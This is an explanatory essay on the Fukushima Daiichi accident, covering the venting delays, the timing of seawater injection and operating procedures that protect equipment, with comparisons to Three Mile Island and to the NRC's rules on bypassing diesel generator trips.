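After the announcement, another six hours passed before anyone set out to open a valve. At 04:01 headquarters sent the government its estimate of the radiation doses that venting would give people living near the plant. Radiation staff tried to take measurements inside the reactor building, but they opened the door, saw white fog and shut it again. Radiation was also rising in the control room that Unit 1 shared with Unit 2, so the shift supervisor moved everyone to the Unit 2 side. At 04:30 the plant's emergency centre forbade work outside the control room because aftershocks might bring another tsunami.

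The operators also had to work out the order in which to open the valves and a route to them in total darkness, and to collect fire-resistant suits, air tanks and masks. Nobody would go in alone. These preparations were necessary, but it is hard to tell whether they had to take six hours, because TEPCO's chronology lists what people did but not how long each task required.

Evacuating residents took up some of the time. On the evening of 11 March, the government had ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave, and by 00:30 the authorities believed they had gone. At 05:44 the prime minister extended the zone to 10 kilometres. According to the Diet commission, most people in that zone first learned of the accident from this order, which came with no further explanation.

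At 08:03 Yoshida set 09:00 as the target for venting. At 08:27 plant staff heard that people were still in part of Okuma, a town to the south, and TEPCO agreed with the prefecture to wait for them. An employee at the town hall helped check on the evacuation, which plant staff considered complete at 09:02. The first team left at 09:04. Waiting for Okuma therefore put the team only four minutes behind the target, although Yoshida may have chosen 09:00 to give residents time to leave.

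### The prime minister's visit

Kan was at the plant from 07:11 to 08:04. The government's Investigation Committee traces the visit to about 02:00, when he concluded that the government's local emergency headquarters was not working properly. His office would have to make decisions about a plant whose condition it did not understand, so he wanted to talk to Yoshida in person and see the tsunami damage. His chief spokesman, Edano, warned him that the trip might bring political criticism. Kan replied that someone had to go because so little information was reaching them.

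TEPCO concluded in its 2011 report that Kan's visit did not directly delay venting, because preparations continued while he was there. It acknowledged that Yoshida had to brief him and other managers had to attend to him. The Diet commission was more critical, finding that the visit took up the plant staff's time and attention and confused the chain of command. Before Kan arrived, the plant's radiation team also had to find him a safe place to land.

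Yoshida set his target for venting one minute before Kan's helicopter took off. This timing fits two explanations. The visit may have kept Yoshida from setting the target sooner, in which case it caused a delay of up to an hour, or Kan may have pressed him into setting it.

Kan's office already distrusted TEPCO's managers, and the Diet commission found that the managers' slow response deepened that distrust. At 06:50, while Kan was on his way to the plant, the industry minister used his legal powers to order TEPCO to vent, five hours after the company had asked for permission to do so.

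Poor communication probably explains much of the suspicion. TEPCO had been telling NISA that it was in the process of venting, but the commission found no confirmation that the decision to vent reached Kan's office or the industry ministry's senior officials. This is hard to reconcile with TEPCO's account that Kan and the minister had both approved the venting, and with the minister's presence at the 03:06 announcement. Kan and the minister must have known that TEPCO intended to vent, but they seem to have lacked an explanation of why it was taking so long.

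### Opening the valves

The first team of two opened the motor-driven valve a quarter of the way at 09:15, as the procedure required. The second team left at 09:24 to open the small air-operated valve by hand in the room that houses the pool, but turned back because they feared exceeding the dose limit. One of the employees received 106 millisieverts. At the assumed 300 millisieverts an hour, that dose would have taken 21 minutes to accumulate, longer than either team seems to have spent in the building, so the radiation on their route was probably higher than planned for.

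Operators tried three times between 10:17 and 10:24 to open the small valve from the control room, hoping that enough air remained in the pipes. Radiation rose near the main gate, then fell again, and by 11:15 plant staff doubted that the venting had been fully effective. Researchers have still not settled whether the valve opened. Chai, Nozaki and colleagues point out in a later conference paper, *Investigation into the Cause of the Dose Rate Increase Near the Main Gate*, that drywell pressure did not clearly fall.

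The remaining option was compressed air from outside. The plant had no portable compressor ready for this, so staff had to find one and an adapter to connect it. They started it at around 14:00, and within half an hour the pressure was dropping. No instrument showed whether the rupture disk had burst, so operators inferred from the falling pressure that the venting had succeeded. TEPCO (2022) has since traced high radiation on the ground floor of the building to contamination inside the vent pipe, which supports that conclusion.

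### Whether TEPCO was stalling

TEPCO's 2012 report denies that there was any hesitation over venting or any intentional delay. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the Diet commission broadly supported it. The commission had little reason to excuse TEPCO, since it blamed the accident on collusion between the company, the government and the regulators. It concluded that preparing the vent without power, as radiation soared, "must have been extremely difficult and time consuming". It attributed the problems to missing plans and poor training rather than to anyone's unwillingness to vent.

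Yoshida also had a strong reason to hurry, because delay would have increased the danger of the containment exploding, which threatened him and everyone else at the plant. According to Travadel, he was so preoccupied with this danger that he did not consider hydrogen collecting in the building around the containment.

Concern about the release affected the timetable, since it was the reason for the chain of approvals and the wait until residents had left. But staff kept preparing while executives sought approval, and the wait for residents added at most an hour after Yoshida set his target. Reluctance played no part in the four and a half hours after the second team turned back, because by then the crews were trying to open the valve by every means they had. The period between the announcement and 08:03 is harder to judge. Some of it may have been hesitation, although the records show no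 one asking for a delay to avoid the release.

Waiting for residents to evacuate also differs from delaying in the hope of saving the reactor. Evacuation reduces the harm from venting, and the decision to vent can already be firm. The risk is that the containment fails while people are still on the road.

If anyone at TEPCO was reluctant, they were protecting the company's reputation, Japan's record of never having vented a containment, or the land and air downwind. The land and air belonged to other people, who might reasonably have wanted TEPCO to hesitate. But a company worried mainly about its reputation can also cite its neighbours' safety, and an outsider could not tell from the delay alone which concern was behind it.

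### Units 2 and 3

At 17:30 on 12 March, Yoshida ordered preparations to vent Units 2 and 3, although neither containment had reached the pressure that required venting. The staff could reuse the procedure they had devised for Unit 1 and could still get to the valves.

At Unit 3, the operators used the lighting generator to power the electric valve that controlled the air supply, then replaced an empty air cylinder. By 08:41 on 13 March, the vent line was open except for the rupture disk, but the pressure was still too low to burst it. At about 09:08, the operators released steam from the reactor into the containment, the pressure rose, and by about 09:20 the containment was venting. The cylinder leaked, however, and the air-operated valve closed again at 11:17.

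At Unit 2, Yoshida gave the order to vent at 10:15 on 13 March, and workers had opened the valves by 11:00. The pressure was again too low to burst the disk. The valves stayed open and the disk unbroken for 24 hours, until the explosion at Unit 3 disabled the electrical circuit holding the air-operated valve open. Workers spent the rest of the day trying to reopen the route from the pool. At 23:35 on 14 March, with the drywell pressure climbing, they decided to vent directly from the drywell. They opened a small valve just after midnight and found it closed again within minutes.

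TEPCO's staff chose to vent through the drywell, the dirtier route, as soon as the cleaner one seemed unlikely to work. This counts against the idea that they were too reluctant to release radioactive material.

### The Science Council's review

The Science Council's working group was more critical. It found "a great reluctance against releasing radioactive materials" in Japan and wrote that the plant's staff held back from venting, partly because they lacked adequate plans for a severe accident. This appears to contradict TEPCO's denial, but the group's evidence concerns how Japanese companies had designed their vents and written their guidance. The group does not identify anyone who held back on the night.

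The Japanese policy of venting as late as possible dates from the 2000s, according to the working group. The utilities' guidance allowed containment pressure to reach twice the design limit before venting. They had taken that figure from strength tests by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, without properly considering that hydrogen might leak out at such pressures. American procedures called for venting before the pressure reached the design limit, and American reactors of this type typically had no rupture disk because it would prevent early venting. The shift manager at an American plant could decide to vent, with advice from the site's emergency centre, whereas in Japan the decision belonged to the site superintendent, and at Unit 1 it went as far as the prime minister.

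The working group thinks this difference came from complacency. Americans in the industry accepted that a small release might be necessary to prevent a larger one. Their Japanese counterparts believed they could prevent any release, so they had little reason to practise venting or to store batteries and compressors for it.

Japan's policy has some justification, because a containment that holds may never need venting, and each hour of delay gives residents more time to leave. But delay can also make the vented gas more radioactive. When the pool is well below boiling point, its water reduces the concentration of radioactive material in the gas to a few percent of its original level or less. An uncooled pool approaches boiling point with time, and near that point it removes very little.

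At Unit 1, Yoshida acted sooner than the guidance required. The pressure at 02:30 was 0.84 MPa, still below twice the design limit, which would be about 0.95 MPa on the scale the plant's staff were using. The American rule would have required venting before the pressure reached the design limit, but the pressure reached that limit before anyone could read the gauge. Adopting that rule would therefore have gained little at Unit 1 without a way to measure the pressure and open the valves during a blackout.

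The policy made a clearer difference at Unit 2. Yoshida had ordered the venting and his crews had opened the valves, so only the rupture disk kept the gas in. The reluctance that mattered there was among the people who had decided years earlier to install the disk.

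## Whether earlier seawater or venting would have changed the outcome

Any hesitation at Fukushima Daiichi did harm only if faster action would have saved something. In each reactor, the fuel was at risk first. After it melted, water and venting could still protect the containment or, if the containment leaked anyway, limit how much radioactive material escaped. Switching to seawater earlier would not have saved the fuel in Unit 1, and probably not in Unit 3. Unit 2 came closest to a different outcome, but its crews had to lower the reactor's pressure before seawater could help.

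### Unit 1's fuel

In TEPCO's simulation, the water in Unit 1 fell below the top of the fuel at about 18:10 on 11 March and below the bottom at 19:40. Core damage began at about 18:50, some 24 hours before seawater went in. Even the first load of fresh water, at about 04:00 the next morning, came more than eight hours after the fuel was completely uncovered.

The reactor vessel probably failed during the night. By 02:45 its pressure had fallen below 1 MPa, which *Resilient Design in Nuclear Energy* (2023) attributes to molten fuel breaking through the vessel. A U.S. Department of Energy reconstruction assumes that a steam pipe broke about six hours after the earthquake and that the bottom of the vessel failed after ten and a half hours, at about 01:15. These times were inputs to its model, so they are not independent evidence of when the vessel failed.

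To save the fuel, the operators would have had to cool it on the evening of 11 March, when the pressure was too high for any fire pump. The isolation condenser could have done so. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state research body, simulated early and late starts of the condenser for the government's inquiry. In the simulations, the early start prevented a meltdown, while the late start made one difficult to avoid (JAEA, 2012).

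The condenser's valves closed automatically when the power failed. The Science Council of Japan's working group estimates that if the designers had made the valves stay in position, as they did with those for the steam-driven pumps in the newer units, the condenser could have run for about eight hours after the tsunami. That would have postponed the meltdown, but to prevent it, the crews would still have had to lower the pressure and connect the fire engines in the extra time.

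### Water that went elsewhere

Much of the water the fire engines pumped never reached a reactor. The crews had no direct connection to the reactor vessels, so they pumped into the fire-fighting pipes. These fed a second network that normally supplies clean water to equipment around the plant, and only one branch of that network led to the reactor. TEPCO's *Examination into water injection by fire engines* lists ten other branches at Unit 1, including the supply to pump seals and a return line to a storage tank. Some had valves that opened automatically when the plant lost power or compressed air.

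The pipe branches were on the plant's drawings from the beginning, and in late March 2011 workers found a large amount of water in Unit 2's steam condenser. TEPCO said the fire engines had pumped several times as much water as the cores needed, and that radiation had kept workers from closing the valves that let some of it escape (The Japan Times, *Water from fire trucks didn't reach Fukushima No. 1 reactor cores*, 2013).

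TEPCO's *Evaluation into the amounts of water injected to Unit 1* estimates how much water reached the reactor. It treats the pipes as a single junction with one branch to the reactor and three to everything else. The flow down each branch is Q = √((P′ − P − H)/C), where P′ is the pressure at the junction, P the pressure at the far end of the branch, H the pressure needed to lift water to the height of that end, and C the resistance of the pipe. The tank and the steam condenser were at atmospheric pressure, while the reactor vessel, which TEPCO assumes had already ruptured, was at the higher pressure of the containment. Water therefore flowed more easily to the tank and condenser than to the reactor.

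| Period at Unit 1 | Assumed containment pressure (MPa) | Pumped (m³/h) | Reached the vessel (m³/h) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March, about 04:00, fresh water | 0.65 | 28.5 | 6.3 | 22% |
| 12 March, 05:46 to 14:53, fresh water, averaged over stoppages | 0.65 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 22% |
| 12 March, 19:04, to 14 March, 01:10, seawater, with one break | 0.50 | 32.4 | 10.8 | 33% |
| From the evening of 14 March, seawater | 0.07 | 39.3 | 18.9 | 48% |

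On these figures, only about 17 of the 80 tonnes of fresh water reached the vessel. That is probably too high, because TEPCO assumed that the fire engines always pumped at about 1 MPa, but the crews recorded 0.46 and 0.65 MPa on the morning of 13 March. The containment pressure also changed little when the engines stopped, as one would expect if hardly any water had been going in. TEPCO accepts that the flow may have been zero at times.

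Venting could also help injection by lowering the containment pressure. In the estimates, at the same pump pressure, three times as much water reaches the vessel when the containment is at 0.07 MPa as when it is at 0.65 MPa.

### Unit 3

At Unit 3, fresh water injection began at 09:25 on 13 March and seawater injection at 13:12. In TEPCO's original simulation, core damage began at about 10:40, 75 minutes after the fresh water injection started. If that estimate is right, a better supply of fresh water, or an immediate start with seawater, might have saved the core.

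TEPCO no longer trusts the simulation on this point. The simulation assumed that the reactor's large steam-driven pump delivered water until the operators shut it down at 02:42, but TEPCO now thinks the flow very likely stopped earlier. When the water gauge came back at 04:00, it showed a level below the top of the fuel. From 07:45 to 08:55 the reading stayed at three metres below the top. Decay heat should have kept boiling off any water left around the fuel, so TEPCO infers that the level had dropped below the gauge's range and below the fuel altogether. The core may therefore have been destroyed, or nearly so, before the fire engines could start pumping.

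The long gap in water injection before 09:25 mattered much more than the type of water. According to a Japanese government report, the gap lasted 6 hours and 43 minutes, and it was longer if the pump had already failed to deliver water. Using seawater could not have shortened the gap, because the reactor's pressure would have kept seawater out too.

The switch from fresh water to seawater stopped the fire engines from pumping for 52 minutes, from 12:20 to 13:12. The diesel fire pump seems to have kept running, so the reactor may have received some water. By then it was probably too late to save the fuel. The reactor's pressure had jumped at about 10:00 and again at about 12:00, possibly because molten fuel was falling into water at the bottom of the vessel. Even if the advice from Tokyo to use fresh water caused the interruption, the interruption is unlikely to have caused the loss of the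 core.

At Unit 3, some of the water pumped toward the reactor also flowed into other pipes. TEPCO reasons that if all the water from the fire engines had reached the reactor, it would have filled the vessel and might have ended the accident.

### Unit 2 and the four-hour margin

Unit 2's core had the best chance of being saved by quicker action because a steam-driven pump kept its fuel covered for about three days. JAEA's *How to Avoid Core Damage in Unit 2* reports a simulation in which researchers varied when that pump stopped and when a fire engine took over. They counted the core as damaged if the fuel's metal casing exceeded 1,500 kelvin (about 1,230°C). They found that core damage could have been avoided if the fire engine had begun injecting water about four hours earlier than it did.

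Watanabe, Ishigaki and colleagues had no model of Unit 2 ready for *Analysis of BWR Station Blackout Accident*, so they adapted one of a larger reactor, with an output of 1,100 megawatts instead of 780. They still found good agreement with the measured pressure and water level. The simulation was least accurate for the first hours after the earthquake, which matter less here than the period after the pump stopped.

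Seawater injection at Unit 2 began at 19:54 on 14 March, so starting four hours earlier would have meant starting at about 16:00. The fire engines had been running since about 15:30, connected and ready to pump seawater, but they could not get any into the reactor because its pressure was higher than theirs. By 16:00 the crews needed to open a relief valve to lower that pressure, and reluctance to use seawater was no longer delaying them.

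The Science Council of Japan's working group describes a debate from about 12:00 to 14:30 over whether to open a relief valve or vent the containment first. Opening the relief valve would send a burst of steam into the already hot containment, which might fail if it had not been vented. The operators tried to vent but could not open the vent valve. They turned to the relief valve at about 16:30, and it opened at 18:02.

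A quicker decision would have helped only a little. The explosion at Unit 3 stopped the injection work at 11:01, and the engines weren't running again until 15:30. Lowering the pressure before then would have made matters worse, because a sudden drop in pressure turns much of the water in the vessel into steam. When the pressure was lowered at 18:02, the water level fell from around the top of the fuel to below the bottom. The crews therefore had about half an hour, from 15:30 to 16:00, when they could have replaced the lost water and still met the deadline. The simulation isn't precise enough to show whether half an hour would have been enough, particularly if some of the water went down other pipes.

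They then lost more time because the fire engine feeding the reactor had run out of fuel. Someone discovered this at 19:20, 30 to 60 minutes after it happened. The engine had probably delivered little water after the valve opened. Once injection resumed, the reactor's pressure rose sharply three times before about 01:20, and each rise may have again kept water out.

Sacrificing the reactor earlier would have avoided this race. If Yoshida had lowered the pressure and switched to seawater on 13 March, the fuel would still have been covered and the crews would not have been working among the debris of Unit 3's explosion. This is the strongest argument against the headquarters official who thought seawater would be wasteful. But it depends on whether the fire engines would have delivered enough water, and nobody then knew how much would leak away.

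### The containments and the release

TEPCO thinks Unit 1's containment was probably leaking by about 04:00 on 12 March. Radiation near the main gate rose between 04:00 and 04:23, and the containment pressure fell from 0.84 MPa at 02:45 to 0.78 MPa at 04:19, although nobody had vented it. To prevent the leak, the crews would have had to vent within about four hours of Yoshida's order instead of fourteen. They might have managed this with a compressor and a rehearsed procedure. Venting by then would also have sent up the stack some of the hydrogen that leaked into the building.

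Venting does not stop molten fuel. The U.S. Department of Energy reconstruction includes a growing leak that begins 50 hours after the earthquake, to represent fuel melting through the containment's steel liner. Robots that TEPCO sent inside in 2022 and 2023 photographed bare steel reinforcement where concrete had disappeared from the pedestal that supports the vessel. More water might have limited such damage. By TEPCO's estimate, more than five times as much water reached the vessel each hour after the change to seawater, because the crews could pump it continuously. That is the best argument for switching sooner at Unit 1, but if the crews had switched at noon, the explosion would probably have cut the hoses about three and a half hours later.

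The pit beside Unit 3, from which crews were drawing seawater, ran low at 01:10 on 14 March. The crews moved the hose and restored Unit 3's supply after about two hours, but Unit 1 got no more water until 20:00. This interruption of almost 19 hours was far longer than any delay plausibly caused by hesitation on 12 March.

Venting at Unit 3 began at about 09:20 on 13 March, close to when the fire engines started, but the building still exploded the next day. The vent valve closed within two hours. Crews reopened it, but containment pressure was rising again by 14:50, and that evening they connected a compressor to hold the valve open. According to the National Diet of Japan's commission, hydrogen from Unit 3 also flowed backwards through ventilation pipes into Unit 4, which was shut for inspection. The Unit 4 building exploded on 15 March, and venting Unit 3 sooner would not have corrected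 the pipework that let the hydrogen in.

Unit 2 is where venting could have made the most difference to the release. TEPCO estimates that a large amount of radioactive material escaped from the unit's drywell, starting at about 07:20 on 15 March. Drywell pressure then fell, which TEPCO says may be because the leak widened or the containment cooled. TEPCO also says the seal at the top of the containment might have begun leaking earlier, while the pressure was high.

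If the crews had been able to vent Unit 2 on 13 March, while its fuel was intact, the steam would have carried little radioactive material, and the containment would have had more room to absorb the later rise in pressure. The valves were open, but the rupture disk blocked the vent line. The Science Council of Japan's working group thinks that early venting through the suppression pool might have limited the releases if Japan's nuclear industry had studied foreign practice and prepared for such venting beforehand.

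The working group also argues that preventing the explosion at Unit 1 could have prevented the meltdowns at Units 2 and 3. This is plausible for Unit 2, where a later explosion closed the vent and interrupted work on injection. It is less convincing for Unit 3, whose operators lacked the battery power to open a relief valve.

### Yoshida's view that nothing could have been faster

Yoshida told the government's investigators that he regretted relying on Unit 1's water gauge and not asking the control room about the isolation condenser. But he doubted that knowing the truth would have helped, because the diesel pump and the fire engines were the best equipment he had. "I think that physically, we could not have gone faster," he said, in Travadel's translation.

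The investigators were less sure, and were surprised by how passive the operators seemed between 18:25 and 21:30 on 11 March, when a condenser valve was shut, no water could reach the reactor and none of the shift leaders alerted the emergency centre. In TEPCO's simulation, an alarm at 18:25 would have come about 25 minutes before core damage began. In that time the crews would have had to restart the condenser, or find batteries, open a relief valve and get a fire engine pumping. Yoshida was probably right about the fuel.

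His actions the following morning are harder to defend. At first a fire engine carried water from the tank to the building about a tonne at a time, delivering only six tonnes between 05:46 and 09:15. The crews then set up a continuous hose line, which delivered 15 tonnes in the next 25 minutes, according to the log. TEPCO doubts the exact times and points out that venting took priority for all staff. Still, the crews could physically have pumped faster if they had laid that line sooner, though they would have been cooling molten fuel by then.

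The Science Council of Japan's working group criticizes the lack of preparation in earlier years. In 2006 and 2008, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave Japan's regulator, NISA, its measures for a plant that loses all power in a terrorist attack, but NISA did not pass them on. The group believes that operators who knew of these measures might have reopened the condenser's valves by hand and prevented the meltdown. However, some of those valves were inside the containment, where workers could hardly have reached them, and the group says elsewhere that it is not certain such measures would have been enough.

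Yoshida was speaking about Unit 1, and his defence does not apply to Unit 2. The working group considers the 70 hours of cooling at Unit 2 enough time to deliberate and act. It blames the failure there on the explosions and on the staff's difficulty understanding the state of the whole unit. It adds that information from the other reactors sometimes confused the staff about what to do first.

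## Procedures and devices that protect equipment

The official who called seawater wasteful had to argue for sparing Unit 2. An operating procedure or an automatic switch can protect equipment without any argument, because somebody decided years earlier how slowly a vessel should cool or when a pump should stop. In an emergency, operators carry out that decision as part of their job and may not notice that they are choosing between the machine and the reactor core.

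### The cooling limit at Unit 1

Unit 1's isolation condenser started automatically at 14:52 on 11 March 2011, six minutes after the earthquake. It had two identical halves, or trains, A and B, each with a pipe that returned condensed steam to the reactor. Together they cooled the reactor so fast that its pressure dropped sharply. At 15:03 the operators stopped both trains by closing a valve on each return pipe.

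According to TEPCO, its operators were following the operating procedure, which allows the reactor vessel to cool by no more than 55°C an hour. If the inner surface of the vessel's thick steel wall cools much faster than the rest, the hotter steel around it keeps it from shrinking, and the resulting stress can enlarge small cracks. A sound vessel should survive one rapid cooling, but each one shortens its working life. The limit also has a safety purpose, because the vessel holds the water that covers the fuel.

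The operators then decided that one train was enough. They left train B off and kept the pressure at about 6 to 7 MPa by opening and closing the return valve on train A. They had just closed the valve when the tsunami arrived.

Several control-room operators gave another reason for the first stop. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), from the regulator that replaced NISA, quotes the National Diet of Japan's commission. The operators told the commission that the rapid fall in pressure had made them suspect a leak, and that they stopped the condenser to check. The commission believed them and thought TEPCO's explanation made no sense. The regulator wanted to examine the testimony, but the National Diet Library would not release it. If the operators' account is right, the first stop had little to do with sparing the vessel. Their later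 use of train A is consistent with both the cooling limit and ordinary pressure control.

Each train had four valves. The two inside the containment ran on alternating current, and the two outside ran on direct current from batteries. Just before the tsunami, only the return valve was closed on each train, so an operator with battery power could have restarted either train by opening that valve.

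The flood made restarting harder. A circuit that detected broken condenser pipes also ran on direct current. Its designers had made it respond to a loss of power as it would to a broken pipe, by signaling all the valves to close. Closing them was meant to keep radioactive steam from escaping if a pipe had really broken. But the valves needed power to move, so how far each one closed depended on which supply failed first.

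When some battery power returned that evening, the control-room lights showed both outer valves on train A closed. The operators had left one of them open, so the automatic signal must have closed it. The signal would presumably have closed the return valve too, so the operators' last action before the tsunami probably made little difference.

At 18:18 the operators opened both outer valves and saw steam coming from the condenser's vent, but it soon stopped. They suspected the inner valves were closed. They also feared the tank had run dry, and they had no pipe ready to refill it. At 18:25 they closed the return valve again and did not reopen it until about 21:30. TEPCO says the tank would normally last about ten hours without refilling. They had little experience to judge by, because their regular tests moved the valves one at a time so that no steam entered the condenser.

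Train B may have been the better one to try. The Science Council of Japan's working group cites an analysis by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, which found that train B's inner valves had probably stayed almost fully open. If so, operators might have restarted the train by opening its two outer valves with a portable battery. The Nuclear Regulation Authority also concluded that train B's inner valves had stayed open, but could not establish the position of train A's.

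### Stopping the pump at Unit 3

The pump that operators stopped at Unit 3 at 02:42 on 13 March belonged to the high-pressure coolant injection system, which can refill a reactor quickly after a pipe breaks. It could deliver 682 tonnes of water an hour, enough to empty its 2,500-tonne tank in less than four hours. At full flow it would also have filled the reactor and shut off automatically, and each restart would have drained the batteries. The operators therefore sent part of the water back to the tank and ran the pump slowly.

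The turbine that drove the pump kept drawing steam, and the reactor's pressure fell. It was down to 2 MPa by 17:30 on 12 March and stayed below 1 MPa from about 19:40. That was too low for the system and should have triggered its automatic shutdown, but the turbine kept turning for another seven hours, at a speed below the range in the operating manual. After 02:00 it slowed further. The operators feared that vibration would destroy it, so they pressed the stop button and closed the steam valve.

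TEPCO defends the operators' decision to stop the pump by pointing out that the pump was no longer getting water into the reactor and that a broken turbine could have leaked steam. It later told the Science Council of Japan's working group that radioactivity in the steam would have hindered the recovery work. The group agrees that the operators had to stop the pump, and it doubts that the pump had cooled the core effectively since 17:30 the previous evening.

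TEPCO told the working group that even when the system was not delivering water, its turbine had kept the reactor's pressure down by using up steam. Two minutes after the operators stopped it, the pressure was 0.58 MPa, low enough for a fire pump to inject water. By 03:55 it was above 4 MPa, because the relief valve that should have kept it down did not move when the operators tried it at 02:45.

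The working group asked whether the operators could have opened the relief valve before stopping the pump. TEPCO answered that this would have lowered the pressure further, made the vibration worse and wrecked the turbine. Protecting the turbine was therefore part of the reason for the order of the steps. If the operators had tried the valve first, the turbine would still have been holding the pressure down when they found that the valve didn't work. They would have risked the turbine, but they were about to switch it off anyway. The steam leak is a better reason for the order they chose, because it could have kept people away from other equipment they needed.

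The working group accepts that order but thinks the operators should first have checked, rather than assumed, that they had enough battery power and that the diesel fire pump was ready. Workers had already begun switching the fire pump's pipes over to the reactor, but with no working phones, the operators in the control room could not ask whether they had finished. The batteries had operated two other valves three minutes earlier, and TEPCO does not know for certain why the relief valve failed.

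Earlier in the accident, nobody had discussed when the pump would have to stop. If they had, someone might have tested the relief valve or brought more batteries while there was time, although the core may already have been losing water by the evening.

### Three Mile Island and the full pressuriser

Operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania reduced emergency cooling on 28 March 1979 while the cooling pumps were working. The plant had pressurised water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. The pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling pipes, controls that pressure. It holds water in the lower part and steam in the upper part. Operators heat the water to raise the pressure and spray cooler water into the steam to lower it.

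At about 4 a.m. the pumps supplying water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

Two minutes later the emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The water level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators had no gauge for the level in the reactor. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators turned one off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

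The operators were trying to keep some steam in the pressuriser. Water hardly compresses, so when it fills the whole system, a small change in temperature or volume can cause a large change in pressure, which can damage pipes or force water through valves meant for steam. Operators call this condition "going solid", and their training had taught them to avoid it. As with the cooling limit at Fukushima, the rule protected equipment that also kept the reactor safe.

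However, the rule misled them because the relief valve was stuck open. The falling pressure let water boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser and out through the valve. The pressuriser was filling while the reactor was losing water. The operators took the high level to mean that the system had too much water, so they cut back the supply that was replacing the loss.

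Soon after 5 a.m. the four large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were now pumping steam as well. Fearing damage to the pumps and the attached pipes, the operators followed their procedures and turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The mixture of steam and water had still been cooling the fuel. Once it stopped circulating, the top of the core dried out and overheated, and about half of the core eventually melted.

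This second decision is the clearer case of protecting machinery, but it's harder to turn into a general rule because a few months later the NRC told operators of such reactors to turn these pumps off early in a small leak. Running them can push more water out through the hole. By then operators also knew they had to keep the emergency injection going.

The commission that President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not blame them alone. Operators at another American plant, Davis-Besse, had cut back emergency cooling in a similar event in 1977, when their reactor was at low power, and little harm followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned in a memo that the same action could uncover a core, and urged the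 company to give operators clear instructions. The company had still not done so when the accident happened thirteen months later.

### Letting emergency equipment destroy itself

Designers can also keep protective devices from stopping equipment that is needed in an emergency. Most large machines have protective trips, devices that stop them when a sensor detects overheating, low oil pressure or an electrical fault. In American nuclear plants, the signal that starts the emergency equipment usually also bypasses many of these trips. A bypassed trip still sounds an alarm, but the machine keeps running until an operator stops it or it breaks.

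Emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants are the main example of equipment whose protection is bypassed in an accident. The NRC's *Issue 110*, a review of whether this practice is safe, reports that a plant may bypass as many as nine trips (automatic shutdowns) on a generator. Most of these trips keep the generator within a narrow range of ideal conditions, and running outside that range is acceptable in an accident. For example, an engine whose cooling water is too hot may be wearing out, but it is still supplying electricity. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.9 allows the bypass only if operators would have enough time to respond to the alarm. Regulatory Guide 1.106 lets plants bypass the overheating protection on valve motors, which run only intermittently.

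A 1984 NRC memorandum questioned the practice of bypassing trips, because a faulty generator might then destroy itself when a brief stop and a simple repair would have saved it. In 1992 NRC staff compared the risks for a simplified plant with two diesel generators, two sets of injection pumps and three emergency feedwater pumps. They estimated the chance of core damage each time the emergency equipment was called on.

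| Assumption | Chance of core damage per emergency start |
|---|---|
| Current practice, with most trips bypassed | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| All trips active, equipment stops twice as often while running | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| All trips active, equipment stops five times as often | 3.4 in 10,000 |

The staff chose the factors of two and five to see which way the risk would move, so these figures do not measure how much good the bypass does. The staff believed that the real increase would be much smaller. They assumed that operators could recover from the extra stops within minutes and would make no more mistakes under the added stress, which made active trips look safer than they might be. But the analysis also left out the longer breakdowns that active trips can prevent by forcing an early stop.

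The NRC kept the bypass mainly because operating records showed that false trips were more common than genuine ones. Enabling all the trips would therefore mostly stop machines with nothing seriously wrong. These stops would also tend to come early in an accident, when the core is changing fastest and the operators are busiest.

A trip can also do lasting harm if someone has to reset it by hand in a place that radiation or steam has made unreachable. NRC rules therefore require that operators can easily reset safety systems, usually from the control room. Some pumps reset and restart automatically.

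### Why some trips stay active

Some trips should stay active because the faults they detect make a machine useless within moments. The overspeed trip is one example, because if a generator suddenly loses its electrical load, its engine can speed up until the machine flies apart. Another trip compares the current at the two ends of the generator's windings, where a difference means that current is leaking through a fault inside. Letting the generator run in these cases gains the operators almost nothing and may damage it beyond repair.

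In an explanation of generator protection, the NRC sees no justification for letting an overcurrent fault continue if the generator can no longer hold its voltage and another generator is available. To guard against a false alarm, the trip that stops the generator takes three separate measurements of the current and acts only when they agree.

Plants differ in which diesel generator trips they bypass. The table uses three entries from the NRC's *List of NPPs*, which records the bypassed trips at each American plant.

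| Trip | Comanche Peak | Callaway | Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine overspeed | Active | Active | Active |
| Fault inside the generator | Active | Active | Active |
| Low oil pressure | Bypassed | Active | Active |
| High crankcase pressure | Bypassed | Active | Active |
| Power flowing back into the generator | Bypassed | Bypassed | Active |
| Loss of the generator's magnetic field | Bypassed | Bypassed | Active |

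Comanche Peak, in Texas, keeps two trips and bypasses eighteen, while Arkansas Nuclear One's Unit 1 bypasses none. The plants differ even on whether to bypass the trip for low oil pressure, which *Issue 110* treats as essential because an engine without oil can seize. An engineer might still bypass it if the pressure sensor is more likely to fail than the oil supply.

A bypass works only if it covers every device that can stop the machine. In 1977 the NRC described a diesel generator whose output breaker had opened unexpectedly, disconnecting it from the equipment it supplied. The plant's owner had fitted a relay to monitor the generator's magnetic field and had correctly arranged to bypass it in an emergency. But the manufacturer had supplied a second relay for the same purpose, and nobody had disconnected it.

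The same principle applies to fire pumps outside the nuclear industry. An ordinary electric motor has a device that cuts the power if the motor draws too much current for too long. The US National Electrical Code allows designers to leave out this overload protection where cutting the power would create a hazard, and gives fire pumps as an example. An overloaded fire pump therefore keeps running even if its motor is burning out, because the motor is worth far less than the building.

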